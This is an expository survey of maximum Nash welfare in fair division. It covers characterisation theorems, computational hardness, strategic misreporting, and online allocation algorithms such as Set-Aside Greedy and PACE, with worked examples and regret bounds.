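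Spliddit, a non-profit website for fair division, adopted the Nash rule for dividing goods on 24 May 2016. Its users state their values by spreading 1,000 points over the goods. Earlier that year, one of four brothers dividing an inheritance had complained about the site's previous algorithm. In a test with three people and five equally valued goods, that algorithm gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others, whereas the Nash rule gives two, two and one. In more than 95% of 1,281 real cases from the site, the Nash rule gave every participant their full maximin share, and it never gave anyone less than three quarters of that share.

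### Do other rules guarantee EF1?

*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) gives a procedure that guarantees EF1 and Pareto optimality, as maximising Nash welfare does. The Nash rule is special in a narrower sense, among rules that maximise some measure of welfare.

*A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (Suksompong, 2022) considers additive welfarist rules, which apply an increasing function g to each agent's utility and pick the allocation with the highest sum. If g is differentiable and the rule guarantees EF1 for all additive values, then g must be the logarithm, up to a positive factor and an added constant. The result holds even with only two agents, and it covers cases where some allocation gives everyone positive utility.

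To see why, suppose agent 1 values each of four identical goods at 100 and agent 2 values each at 1. EF1 requires that each agent get two goods, however much either values them. Maximising the sum of square roots of utilities (the p-mean with p = 1/2) gives all four goods to agent 1. The p-mean with p = −1 gives three to agent 2, as does maximising the minimum utility. The Nash product is 400 for an even split and 300 for a three-to-one split, and changing either agent's value per good doesn't change which split has the larger product. Suksompong's proof adds one slightly less valuable good to cases like this and shows that g((k + 1)x) − g(kx) must be the same for every x, which is true only of the logarithm.

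Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, remove the assumption that the rule adds up separate scores. They allow any welfare function of the agents' utilities that is continuous and strictly increasing when all utilities are positive. They show that the Nash rule is still the only one that guarantees EF1 for all additive values.

Celine and colleagues return to additive welfarist rules and ask which ones guarantee EF1 when the agents' values are restricted.

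| Agents' values | Additive welfarist rules that guarantee EF1 |
|---|---|
| Each agent values all goods equally | Nash only |
| Every value is one of two numbers | Nash only |
| Same total for every agent, three or more agents | Nash only |
| Same total for every agent, two agents | Nash and some others, including p-means with p below 0 |
| Whole numbers | Nash and some others, including harmonic welfare |
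| 0 or 1 | All rules with strictly concave g |

Harmonic welfare scores a utility of x as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x, which grows much like a logarithm but is 0 at x = 0. Maximising it can therefore leave an agent with nothing when the gains to others are large enough, as happens in the ten-agent case. Spliddit's points are whole numbers, so EF1 alone is no reason for the site to prefer the Nash rule to harmonic welfare. The uniqueness result depends on allowing values in any units, so it has much in common with the axiom of individual-scale invariance.

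Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, show that the Nash rule remains the only welfarist rule that qualifies when EF1 is weakened to envy-freeness up to k goods, for every fixed k. The same is true under the still weaker requirement that each agent would reach a 1/N share after receiving k more goods. Both results hold even if each agent values all goods equally.

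The proof divides so many identical goods that k of them hardly matter, which forces the rule to choose a nearly equal split. An equal split must therefore have at least as much welfare as any other split of the same goods. It follows that welfare can't rise when one agent's utility grows by a small percentage and another's shrinks by the same percentage. Repeating this step many times multiplies one utility by some factor and divides the other by the same factor, so welfare can't rise under that change either. The same argument applies to the opposite change, so welfare can't fall and must depend only on the product of the utilities.

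All of these theorems compare the Nash rule only with other welfarist rules. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, consider every possible rule, but only for agents who either want a good or don't. They prove that any rule must maximise Nash welfare if it satisfies EF1 and four other axioms:

- No agent can gain by misreporting.
- Relabelling the goods doesn't change anyone's utility.
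- The rule hands out every good that somebody wants and no others.
- If an agent stops wanting a good they didn't receive, the allocation stays the same.

EF1 and Pareto optimality would not be enough here. Suppose there are eight goods, and agent 1 wants the first four while agent 2 wants the last six. The Nash rule gives each agent four goods that they want. Giving agent 1 only the first two and agent 2 the other six is also envy-free and Pareto optimal. The theorem is not specific to the logarithm, though. With such values, every strictly concave g leads to the same allocations, and so does maximising the smallest utility, then the second smallest, and so on.

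### Computing the maximum

With indivisible goods, finding the allocation with the highest product of utilities is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP. Kroer (2024) gives a short proof in *AI, Games, and Markets* using two agents with identical values. The product is highest when their utilities are as close as possible, so a polynomial-time algorithm for maximising it could be used to check whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard.

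Many practical cases can still be solved quickly. The algorithm that Caragiannis and colleagues designed for Spliddit solves cases with 50 agents and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. It relies on utilities being whole numbers of points, so it can replace the logarithm with linear constraints that are exact at those numbers.

Larger problems can be solved approximately. An algorithm has approximation factor α if it always achieves at least 1/α of the highest possible geometric mean. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* achieved a factor of e^(1/e), or about 1.445, for additive values. *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare* (Viswanathan, 2026) lowered this factor by a small constant that the theorem doesn't specify, the first improvement in over eight years.

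Viswanathan's algorithm first gives each agent a lottery over bundles, so that together the lotteries hand out each good once in expectation. It then converts the lotteries into an actual allocation. A known way of doing this lowers an agent's expected log utility by at most 1/e, which explains the old factor. An agent loses that much only if its lottery contains, in expectation, 1 − 1/e units of goods it values far more than the rest. When most agents are like this and largely agree on which goods are valuable, the new algorithm allocates the valuable goods first and then gives more of the minor goods to agents who did not get one.

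Approximating the maximum Nash welfare within a factor below about 1.069 is NP-hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) raises this threshold to about 1.076, assuming the unique games conjecture, an unproved hypothesis that many hardness results rely on. The best possible factor could still be anywhere between that threshold and just below 1.445.

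These factors apply to the geometric mean. For the product, they must be raised to the power N, so with ten agents 1.445 becomes about 40. A good approximation can therefore be very unfair to one person. If nine of ten agents get the same utility as in the best allocation and the tenth gets 3% of it, the geometric mean is still within a factor of 1.43 of the maximum. EF1 can also fail, because its proof requires that moving a good between agents cannot raise the product. *Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations* addresses this problem by looking for approximations that keep more of the fairness guarantees.

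### Misreporting

All these guarantees concern the values agents report. An agent who multiplies all their values by the same number doesn't change the outcome, but one who misstates their relative sizes can gain. In the example with land and water, agent 2 could report values of 7.5 and 2.5 instead of 6 and 4. The Nash solution then gives agent 2 a third of the land instead of a sixth, along with all the water. Agent 2's true utility rises from 5 to 6, and agent 1's falls from 6.67 to 5.33. By understating the value of the water, which they would get anyway, agent 2 appears worse off and so receives more land.

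*An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Mechanism* shows that agents in Eisenberg and Gale's betting mechanism can gain by misreporting, but that this incentive disappears in the limit as the number of agents grows.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues show in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations: One Rule to Rule Them All* that when goods are indivisible and each agent either wants a good or doesn't, no group of agents can gain by misreporting together under the Nash rule with suitable tie-breaking. The rule must be free to discard goods that nobody wants. With general additive values, truthfulness, fairness and efficiency conflict. Spliddit's users can give a good any whole number of points up to 1,000, so the guarantee for yes-or-no values doesn't apply to them.

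## Goods that arrive one at a time in an adversarial order

A food bank distributes each day's donations without knowing tomorrow's, and a university allocates computing time without knowing who will face a deadline next month. *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2020) models such problems with N agents and T rounds. In each round, one divisible good arrives, the agents' values for it become known, and the algorithm must split it immediately and irrevocably. The objective is the geometric mean of the agents' total utilities over all T rounds.

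The sum of utilities is easy to maximise in this setting, because each good can go to whoever values it most. The split that maximises the geometric mean of utilities also depends on what each agent will get later.

An algorithm's competitive ratio is the highest Nash welfare possible with the whole sequence known from the start, divided by the algorithm's Nash welfare, on the sequence where this quotient is largest. One can imagine an adversary who chooses each good after seeing how the algorithm split the earlier ones. Randomising doesn't help the algorithm, because the geometric mean is concave, so handing out the expected shares instead would give at least as much welfare.

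Splitting every good equally gives each agent 1/N of its value for all the goods together. No allocation can give an agent more than all the goods, so the competitive ratio of this crude method is at most N.

### The hard sequence

Without further information, no algorithm can improve on N by more than a constant factor. Banerjee and colleagues prove this with a sequence of N goods. All agents value the first good equally. At least one of them receives no more than 1/N of it, and the adversary sets that agent's value for every later good to zero. The other agents all value the second good equally, and far more than the first. One of them receives at most 1/(N − 1) of it, and the adversary sets that agent's later values to zero as well. This continues until one agent is left.

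With hindsight, each good should have gone entirely to the agent about to drop out, since everyone else had much better goods to come. The algorithm gave the first dropout at most 1/N of that amount, the second at most about 1/(N − 1), and so on. These fractions multiply to 1/N!, so the competitive ratio is at least about the Nth root of N!. This bound is about 4.5 for ten agents and approaches N/e as N grows.

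Suppose there are three agents and the goods are worth 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 to those still interested. Equal splits give the agents roughly 0.33, 500 and 1,000,000, whereas the best allocation gives them 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000. The ratio of the best Nash welfare to that of equal splits is the cube root of 3 × 2 × 1, or about 1.8. Favouring one agent in the first round makes the ratio worse, because the adversary then drops one of the others.

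The two allocations have almost the same total utility, but Nash welfare measures the first agent's loss as a fraction of what that agent could have had.

### Predicting each agent's total value

The results change if the algorithm is also given a prediction for each agent i of V_i, its value for all the goods together. Banerjee and colleagues use these predictions in an algorithm called Set-Aside Greedy, which cuts every good in half. It splits the first half equally, so agent i is guaranteed a value of at least V_i/(2N). It divides the second half to maximise the sum of the logs of the agents' *predicted utilities*. An agent's predicted utility is the value it has gained from the second halves so far, plus 1/(2N) of its predicted total.

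Plain greedy, which maximises Nash welfare at the end of each round, lacks this extra term and has a ratio of order N even if all agents have the same total value. It gives too much to agents who have very little so far. Suppose one of two agents has utility 0.0001 and values the current good at 0.001, while the other has utility 0.1 and values it at 0.1. Plain greedy gives the first agent 95% of the good, because even a tiny gain is large relative to that agent's utility. If both agents have a total value of 1, Set-Aside Greedy adds 0.25 to each one's utility before comparing them, and the second agent gets all of the half that is allocated greedily.

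The case of exact predictions shows where the logarithm comes from. Let w_i be agent i's predicted utility after a round, and let the round's price p_t be the highest value of v_it/w_i among the agents. An agent's final utility u_i is never below w_i, because the equal halves eventually give the agent the V_i/(2N) that the algorithm counted in advance. So v_it/u_i ≤ p_t for every agent and every good. The rest of the proof has three steps.

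1. Take the best allocation in hindsight and divide each agent's utility in it by u_i. Each unit of good t contributes at most p_t to these quotients, so they add up to at most the sum of all the prices. Their geometric mean is the competitive ratio on this sequence. It can't exceed their arithmetic mean, so it is at most the sum of the prices divided by N.
2. The greedy half goes only to agents for whom v_it/w_i equals the price. As the algorithm hands it out, the sum of the logs of predicted utilities rises by at least p_t per unit, and so by at least p_t/2 in all. The prices therefore add up to at most twice the total rise in this sum.
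3. Agent i's predicted utility starts at V_i/(2N) and can rise by at most V_i/2, which makes it N + 1 times as large. Its log rises by at most log(N + 1).

The competitive ratio is therefore at most 2 log(N + 1), with natural logarithms. Banerjee and colleagues state the bound as log(2N), which drops the factor of 2 from the second step, but the order is the same. For 1,000 agents the bound is about 14, whereas no algorithm without predictions can guarantee better than about 370. For ten agents it is 4.8, slightly above the lower bound of 4.5 without predictions, so the bounds guarantee a clear benefit from predictions only for large groups.

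Overestimates weaken the bound more than underestimates. If agent i's prediction is too high by a factor of up to c_i, the bound is multiplied by the geometric mean of these factors. If it is too low by a factor of up to d_i, the average of log d_i is added to log N. Predictions that are all ten times too high make the bound ten times as large, while predictions that are all ten times too low add only 2.3 to the logarithm. The greedy half gives too little to an agent with an inflated prediction, as if the agent were already well provided for, and the equal half never makes up the difference. Someone who knows that no prediction is more than ten times too high can divide them all by ten, so that only the smaller penalty applies. However bad the predictions are, the equal half keeps the ratio at or below 2N.

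Even exact predictions can't bring the ratio much below log N. Banerjee and colleagues prove that no algorithm achieves a ratio of order (log N)^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. In their construction, every agent has a total value of 1. Some agents will later have a good to themselves, while the others will all have to share one last good. The early goods should go to the second group, but the algorithm can't tell who is in it because the agents look identical early on. The adversary repeats this step until nearly everyone is in the second group.

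### Balanced instances

*Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the predictions with the assumption that an instance is λ-balanced, meaning that no agent's total value for all the goods is more than λ times another's. In the three-agent example λ is about a million, and in hard sequences of this kind it grows exponentially with N. Huang and colleagues argue that such large differences in total value are rare in practice.

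Their Half-and-Half algorithm also splits half of each good equally. In the greedy half, it replaces the predicted share with S/(2λN²), where S is the sum of all agents' values for all goods so far, including the current one. It can safely count this amount in advance because the equal halves eventually give every agent at least this much. This guarantee follows from balance, which implies that the final S is at most λN times any one agent's total.

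Early mistakes, made while S is small and uninformative, do limited harm. Until S reaches half the smallest utility in the best allocation, the goods that have arrived can account for at most half of anyone's utility in that allocation. From then on, the argument about rising logs applies, and the ratio is at most 4 log(4λ²N³), which is of order log(λN). The constants are large enough that, with λ = 2, this bound falls below the N that equal splitting guarantees only when there are more than 60 agents.

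An algorithm that doesn't know λ can guess it at random from the list 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, where each number is the square of the previous one. Guessing worsens the bound by a further factor of order (log log λ)². Huang and colleagues also prove that the logarithmic dependence on λ is nearly the best possible, up to the point where the bound reaches order N.

Balance depends on the units in which each agent's values are measured, although the allocation with the highest Nash welfare does not. If one agent scores goods out of 10 and another out of 1,000, λ can be large just because the scales differ. Dividing each agent's values by that agent's predicted total solves this problem. If the predictions are at most c times too high and d times too low, the rescaled instance is cd-balanced. The ratio is then of order log(cdN), apart from log log factors, even if c and d are unknown.

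Huang and colleagues also consider μ-impartial instances, in which the agents' utilities under the best allocation differ by a factor of at most μ. For these instances they achieve a ratio of order (log μ)², again up to log log factors, regardless of the number of agents. This condition also depends on the units used to measure each agent's utility.

### The greedy rule

Splitting half of every good equally among the agents protects against the worst case but is wasteful when the sequence is harmless. Suppose each agent has a favourite type of good, worth 1 to that agent and 0.01 to everyone else. Agents then get little more than half of their favourite goods, when they could have nearly all of them.

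*Greedy-Based Online Fair Allocation with Adversarial Input* (Yang, Liao and Kroer, 2023) studies a greedy rule for whole goods that reserves nothing and needs no predictions. The rule gives each good to the agent with the highest ratio of value for that good to utility so far, which raises Nash welfare most.

The rule can do very badly even with two agents. Suppose agent 1 values every good at 1, and agent 2's values triple each round. After each agent has received one good, agent 2 gets everything else, because each new good is worth more to agent 2 than all the earlier ones combined. Agent 1 ends up with one good out of 100. The best allocation gives agent 2 only the last four goods, which preserves about 99% of agent 2's utility and raises agent 1's from 1 to 96. The competitive ratio on this sequence is about 9.7.

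Yang and colleagues exclude such cases with two assumptions. Each agent's total value must grow without limit as T grows, and each agent's smallest non-zero value must be at least ε times its largest. Unlike balance, the second assumption compares an agent's values only with each other, so it does not depend on units.

If ε = 1, meaning that each agent either wants a good or doesn't, the greedy rule's ratio is at most the Nth root of N! in the limit of large T. For smaller ε, the bound is a constant times (N!)^((1+α)/N), where α can be any positive number and the constant doesn't depend on N or T.

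The case ε = 1 can be explained by starting with the agent who ends up with the fewest goods. A good never goes to an agent with more goods if one with fewer wants it, so each other agent holds at most one more of the goods this agent wants than this agent has in total. Even if this agent received every good it wants, its utility would be multiplied by at most about N. Yang and colleagues show that the agent with the next fewest goods could have at most about N − 1 times as much utility in the best allocation, and so on for the remaining agents. Multiplying these factors again gives N!.

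No deterministic algorithm can do better under these assumptions. The adversary can still make later goods far more numerous, though it can no longer make them far more valuable. It presents the hard sequence in phases, each much longer than the last, and after each phase the worst-off remaining agent values none of the later goods.

The greedy rule nevertheless keeps envy low. In the limit, no agent values another's bundle at more than 1 + 2 log(1/ε) times its own, which is 5.6 for ε = 0.1 and 1 for ε = 1. So ten agents can be free of envy while Nash welfare is 4.5 times lower than it could have been. The first agent to drop out envies no one because the goods it wanted were split equally among all ten, but it could have had all of them with little loss to the others.

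A stronger assumption removes the dependence on N. Suppose each agent's values are scaled so that the largest is 1, and their total is at least cT for some constant c. Yang and colleagues show that PACE, a version of the greedy rule originally designed for random arrivals, then has a ratio of at most (1 + 2 log(1/ε))/c. The hard phases violate this assumption because the agents who drop out early value only a vanishing share of the goods.

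For divisible goods that each agent is either eligible for or not, the greedy rule is called water-filling because it always tops up the eligible agents who have the least. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg, 2026) proves that no algorithm has a better worst case, even one that knows the number of goods and their total amount in advance. The result also holds for every p-mean with p up to 1.

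### Other p-means

When values can vary freely, the guarantee an algorithm can achieve depends heavily on p. *The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2025) determines the best possible competitive ratios for nearly all p, assuming that every agent's total value is 1. Knowing the totals is enough if they are within a constant factor of each other. Without such knowledge, the hard sequence forces a ratio of order N for every p ≤ 0.

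| Range of p | Best ratio, apart from smaller factors | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/log N to 1 | 1/p | An earlier one by Devanur and Jain |
| −1/log N to 1/log N | log N | Nashian Greedy |
| Below −1/log N, but tending to 0 as N grows | N^\|p\| | Nashian Greedy |
| −1 to a fixed negative number | N^(\|p\|/(\|p\|+1)) | Nashian Greedy |
| −∞ to −1 | √N | Mixed Greedy |

For a million agents, ignoring constants, these rates are 2 at p = 1/2, 14 at p = 0, 100 at p = −1/2, and 1,000 for all p ≤ −1.

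Nashian Greedy works much like Set-Aside Greedy. It splits half of each good equally and allocates the rest to raise Nash welfare as fast as possible. By the same argument about prices, the quotient of an agent's utility in any other allocation and its utility under the greedy part (counting a base of 1/N for the equal split) averages at most log(N + 1) across agents. This gives the result for p = 0 directly. It also limits how many agents can do badly, since at most a fraction log(N + 1)/k of them could be k times better off in the other allocation. The ratio gets worse as p falls because those few agents matter more.

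An example that Banerjee and colleagues use for the minimum shows how large the difference can be. It has 10,000 agents in 100 groups of 100, and every good is worth 1/2 to each agent who wants it. All the members of a group want the same early good. Later, 99 of them each get a good that nobody else wants, while the last one shares one final good with the 99 unlucky members of the other groups. An algorithm that can't identify the unlucky agents in advance splits the early goods equally, which leaves each unlucky agent with 0.01. With foresight, everyone could have had at least 0.5, so the minimum is a fiftieth of what it could have been. Nash welfare is only about 3% lower than it could have been, because 99% of the agents still get at least 0.5.

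Mixed Greedy therefore also reserves part of each good for the worst-off agents, those with the lowest sum of current utility and a small fraction of the value still to come. The sum includes future value because an agent with little so far may not have seen its best goods yet. The Nash component ensures that no more than about √(N log N) agents are at serious risk of low utility at any one time, so the reserved part is enough to keep every agent's utility within a factor of roughly √N of the best achievable minimum.

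## Goods drawn from a distribution, with values known or learned

The lower bounds in the previous section depend on an adversary who can make early goods misleading about later ones. If each good is instead drawn independently from the same distribution, past goods are representative of future ones, and an algorithm's Nash welfare per round can approach the best possible. The objective is still the geometric mean of the agents' total utilities over all T rounds. Most of the algorithms below give each good entirely to one agent, which over many rounds does almost as well as splitting goods.

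### The pacing algorithm

*Online Market Equilibrium with Application to Fair Division* (Gao, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2021) introduces PACE, the version of the greedy rule mentioned in the previous section. PACE works like an auction with artificial money. Each agent has a budget of 1/N per round and a multiplier β. When a good arrives, each agent bids its value for the good times β, and the highest bidder receives it. PACE then sets each agent's β to 1/(Nū), where ū is the agent's average utility per round so far. An agent that has received little therefore bids a larger share of its value next time.

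An agent with no utility yet would otherwise have an infinite multiplier, so PACE keeps every multiplier between a lower limit slightly below 1/N and an upper limit slightly above 1. These limits are suitable when values are scaled so that each agent's average value for a good is 1.

Suppose that in each round a crate arrives for two food pantries, and it is equally likely to hold rice or fruit. Rice is worth 1.6 to pantry 1 and 1.2 to pantry 2, while fruit is worth 0.4 to pantry 1 and 0.8 to pantry 2. The multipliers start at 0.75 and must stay between 0.48 and 1.05. In cells with two numbers, the first is for pantry 1.

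| Round | Crate | Multipliers | Bids | Winner | Average utilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rice | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.20, 0.90 | Pantry 1 | 1.60, 0 |
| 2 | Rice | 0.48, 1.05 | 0.76, 1.26 | Pantry 2 | 0.80, 0.60 |
| 3 | Fruit | 0.63, 0.83 | 0.25, 0.67 | Pantry 2 | 0.53, 0.67 |
| 4 | Rice | 0.94, 0.75 | 1.50, 0.90 | Pantry 1 | 0.80, 0.50 |
| 5 | Fruit | 0.63, 1.00 | 0.25, 0.80 | Pantry 2 | 0.64, 0.56 |

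In round 2, pantry 2 gets the rice although pantry 1 values it more, because pantry 1 already has a crate and pantry 2 has nothing. The values are in the same proportions as in the earlier land and water example, so the long-run Nash optimum again gives pantry 2 all the fruit and a sixth of the rice. The average utilities are 0.67 and 0.50, which correspond to multipliers of 0.75 and 1. At those multipliers, both pantries bid 1.2 for rice, and pantry 2 outbids pantry 1 for fruit.

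### Why pacing approaches the Nash optimum

When all the goods are known in advance, the Nash optimum gives each good to an agent with the highest ratio of value to final utility. PACE uses the same rule with utility so far in place of final utility. To see why this works, take any allocation with average utilities u_i and any positive multipliers β_i. Since log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, setting x = Nβ_i u_i gives

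log u_i ≤ Nβ_i u_i − 1 − log(Nβ_i).

Now average this over the agents. The left side becomes the log of Nash welfare, and the first term on the right becomes the sum of β_i u_i. That sum can't exceed the expected highest bid, because each good adds at most its highest bid to it. So, for any multipliers,

log of Nash welfare ≤ E[max β_i v_i] − 1 − (1/N) Σ log(Nβ_i).

The two sides are equal when every good goes to a highest bidder and each β_i is 1/(Nu_i). Both conditions hold at the Nash optimum, so the right multipliers are the ones that minimise this upper bound.

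Dual averaging is a general method for minimising a function of this kind from random samples. A small increase in β_i raises the highest bid at a rate of v_i if agent i wins the round, and does not change it otherwise. This rate equals the utility that agent i receives in the round. The method averages the rates from all rounds so far to get ū_i, then chooses the multipliers that minimise the sum over agents of ū_i β_i − (1/N) log β_i. The minimum is at β_i = 1/(Nū_i), which is the PACE update.

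The logarithm gives the upper bound a minimum amount of curvature as long as the multipliers stay within fixed limits. Gao and colleagues use this curvature to prove that the mean squared error of the multipliers and the average utilities is of order (log t)/t after t rounds. The typical error in an agent's average utility is therefore of order √(log t / t), and average envy also shrinks to zero. The constants in the proof grow quickly with N, but convergence was much faster than they suggest in experiments with 100 to 2,876 agents. After ten rounds per agent, most quantities were on average within 5% of their equilibrium values.

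Choosing safe limits on the multipliers requires knowing the agents' optimal utilities in advance, and an adversary can exploit the limits. *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) removes both the limits and the scaling of values. With equal budgets, the result is the greedy rule from the previous section.

Removing the limits makes the proof harder, because an agent might by chance go a long time without seeing a good it values, which would make its multiplier infinite. Yang, Liao and colleagues show that this soon becomes very unlikely. After on the order of N log t rounds, ignoring a smaller term, every agent's average utility stays above a fixed positive level with high probability, because an agent that falls behind outbids the others once a good it values arrives. The utilities then converge at the same (log t)/t rate as before.

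### Regret in Nash welfare

Nash welfare can be close to its maximum even when individual utilities are not close to their values in the best division. For the three crates of rice and two of fruit in the table, the best division in hindsight gives average utilities of 0.693 and 0.52. PACE gave 0.64 and 0.56, so pantry 1 got 8% less utility than in the best division and pantry 2 got 8% more. These errors almost cancel in the product, so Nash welfare was 0.3% below the maximum.

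Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization*, prove that regret shrinks faster than the errors in utility. For every p-mean with finite p below 1, they analyze a greedy algorithm that gives each good to the agent whose gain raises the p-mean most. At p = 0 this is again the ratio rule. The greedy algorithm's expected per-round regret is at most a constant times N(log T)/T, so its cumulative regret grows no faster than log T. An earlier algorithm by Balseiro and Xia has per-round regret of order 1/T, but it works only if the distribution of goods is known.

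The proof for Nash welfare follows from the upper bound above. Let Φ be t times the log of the Nash welfare of the agents' average utilities after t rounds.

1. In each round, Φ rises by at least the highest bid − 1 − (1/N) Σ log(Nβ_i), apart from an error of order 1/t. One good changes an average over t rounds by order 1/t, so the curvature of the logarithm costs order 1/t², and Φ multiplies this by t.
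2. The multipliers depend only on earlier goods. The expected value of the expression in step 1 is therefore at least the minimum of the upper bound, which is at least the expected log of the best Nash welfare in hindsight.
3. The errors 1/t add up to order log T over T rounds. Dividing by T gives (log T)/T.

This argument works only if every agent's average utility stays away from zero, because the logarithm is very steep there. The greedy rule ensures this with high probability after a short initial period.

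The result so far concerns the log of welfare. If log welfare falls short of the optimum by r, welfare itself is e^(−r) times the optimum. The loss is then a fraction 1 − e^(−r) of the optimum, which is at most r. In the pantry example, r is about 0.003 and the best Nash welfare is 0.600, so the loss is at most about 0.0018. Because utilities are bounded, the best welfare is bounded too, so regret in welfare shrinks at least as fast as regret in log welfare.

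### Shifting distributions and historical samples

Real donations vary with the season and the day of the week. *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* (2022) studies PACE with its limits under such variation, and Yang, Liao and colleagues study PACE without the limits. One of their models divides time into independent blocks, such as weeks, and allows any dependence between goods in the same block. If no block is longer than L rounds, the mean squared error in utilities is of order L²/t + δ, ignoring logarithms and powers of N. Here δ is the average distance of the blocks' distributions from the overall one. A weekly cycle that repeats exactly has δ = 0 and only slows convergence. If the distribution differs from week to week, some error can remain however long the algorithm runs.

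One application is an app that directs blood donors to hospitals, where the donors available on a given day may have a lot in common. With each day as a block, the mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to the number of days.

The same rule also achieves the worst-case ratios from the previous section, under the assumptions given there. A platform can therefore use it without first deciding whether arrivals are random, shifting or adversarial, though the guarantee is much weaker if they are adversarial.

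If the distribution can change arbitrarily from one round to the next, no algorithm can make per-round regret vanish without further information. Yang, Kumar and Kroer show that one historical sample from each round's distribution is enough. For a food bank, these samples could come from the record of last week's donations. Learning all T distributions accurately enough would take on the order of T such records.

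The algorithm uses the historical goods for the remaining rounds as a forecast. In each round, it finds the allocation of the current good and the forecast goods that would maximise final welfare, given what the agents already have. It allocates the current good that way, then updates the agents' utilities and repeats the calculation in the next round. Per-round regret is again of order N(log T)/T.

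One sample suffices because the algorithm loses little compared with a planner who has the same past but knows the actual future goods. Random differences between forecast and reality change the multipliers by order 1/√T, so the two choose different agents only when the highest bids are nearly equal. This happens in a fraction of rounds of order 1/√T, and each wrong choice loses only order 1/√T. The total loss over T rounds therefore stays nearly constant as T grows.

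The result assumes that no small range of values is too likely, which keeps near-ties from being common, and that every agent's optimal average utility stays above a fixed level. If the historical distributions differ from the current ones, per-round regret is of order 1/√T + W, up to logarithmic factors. W is the average Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far the historical values would have to shift to match the current distribution. Outdated data can therefore cause a loss per round that persists as T grows.

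### Learning values after allocation

A food bank may not know how useful a crate will be to a pantry until the pantry has received it. Yamada, Komiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Division from Bandit Feedback*, study this problem with N agents and m types of goods. The planner sees the type of each good, gives it to one agent, and then observes only that agent's utility, with random noise. The planner must learn Nm average values, one for each pair of agent and type. Cumulative regret over T rounds is T times the best Nash welfare per round, minus the geometric mean of the agents' accumulated utilities.

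If PACE runs on the average utilities observed so far, cumulative regret can grow in proportion to T. When an agent's first few goods of some type happen to be worthless, its estimated value for that type is zero, and PACE is unlikely to give the agent that type again. Without new observations, the estimate doesn't improve.

One of Yamada and colleagues' algorithms avoids this by handing out goods at random for the first T₀ rounds, then fixing its estimates and running PACE on them. After this trial phase, each pair has about T₀/(Nm) observations, so the estimates are off by order √(Nm/T₀). Regret comes from the trial phase, from wrong estimates, and from PACE's own error of order √T. The total is of order

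T₀ + T√(Nm/T₀) + √T,

ignoring logarithms and the constant on the last term. Choosing T₀ = T^(2/3)(Nm)^(1/3) balances the first two terms and gives regret of order T^(2/3)(Nm)^(1/3). With ten agents, ten types and 100,000 rounds, the trial phase lasts 10,000 rounds and gives about 100 observations per pair.

A more adaptive algorithm runs PACE on upper confidence bounds, which favours pairs with few observations. Nobody has proved a regret bound for it, because the standard analysis of dual averaging requires inputs from a fixed distribution, whereas the confidence bounds keep changing. A modified version holds the confidence bounds fixed and restarts PACE whenever the number of observations for some pair reaches a power of 2, so the number of restarts grows only like Nm log T. Yamada and colleagues prove that this version has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors and a polynomial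 factor in N and m.

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a cumulative loss below order √(mT). With known values the loss was only of order log T, so for large T most of the loss comes from having to learn the values.

The experiments use three datasets, each with ten agents: random values, ratings of jokes, and people's willingness to pay for household items. Ordinary UCB, which gives each good to the agent with the highest confidence bound, had higher Nash regret than random allocation on all three. It maximises total utility and so leaves some agents with very little. Both trial-then-PACE and PACE with confidence bounds eventually beat PACE with plain averages, though they did worse at first because they spent more rounds exploring.

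Learning a separate value for every pair of agent and good type is impossible if most types appear only a few times. In *Keep Everyone Happy*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) predict values from features of the agent and the good, as a delivery platform might when matching customers with restaurants. Their main objective is a weighted sum of utilities that gives more weight to worse-off agents, and they extend the method to Nash welfare. Their regret compares each choice with the best choice given what the agents already have. This leaves out the effect of an early mistake on later rounds, so it isn't comparable with the regret that Yamada and colleagues bound.

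### Fairness as a constraint

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024), in *Honor Among Bandits*, use the same kind of feedback but maximise total utility subject to a fairness constraint. In each round, the algorithm chooses a lottery over agents for every type of good before seeing which type arrives. The constraint is either envy-freeness in expectation, which means that no agent expects to do better with another agent's chances, or proportionality in expectation, which means that each agent expects at least as much utility as if all agents had an equal chance at every good. The probability that the chosen constraint holds in every round must be at least 1 − 1/T. Regret is the difference in expected total utility between the best fair lotteries and the algorithm's lotteries.

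Giving every agent an equal chance of receiving each good is fair whatever their values are, so the algorithm explores this way for about T^(2/3) rounds. It then considers the lotteries that would be fair for every set of values consistent with the data, and uses those with the highest estimated total utility for the remaining rounds.

At this point the estimates are off by order T^(−1/3). The best fair lotteries may satisfy a constraint with little or no slack, so the algorithm needs a safety margin about as large as this error. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this margin adds only order T^(−1/3) to the regret per round. For proportionality, agents with more than their fair share give up some of the surplus, which is divided equally among everyone. Envy-freeness is harder, because moving goods between two agents can make a third envious. In both cases cumulative regret is of order T^(2/3),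 up to logarithmic factors.

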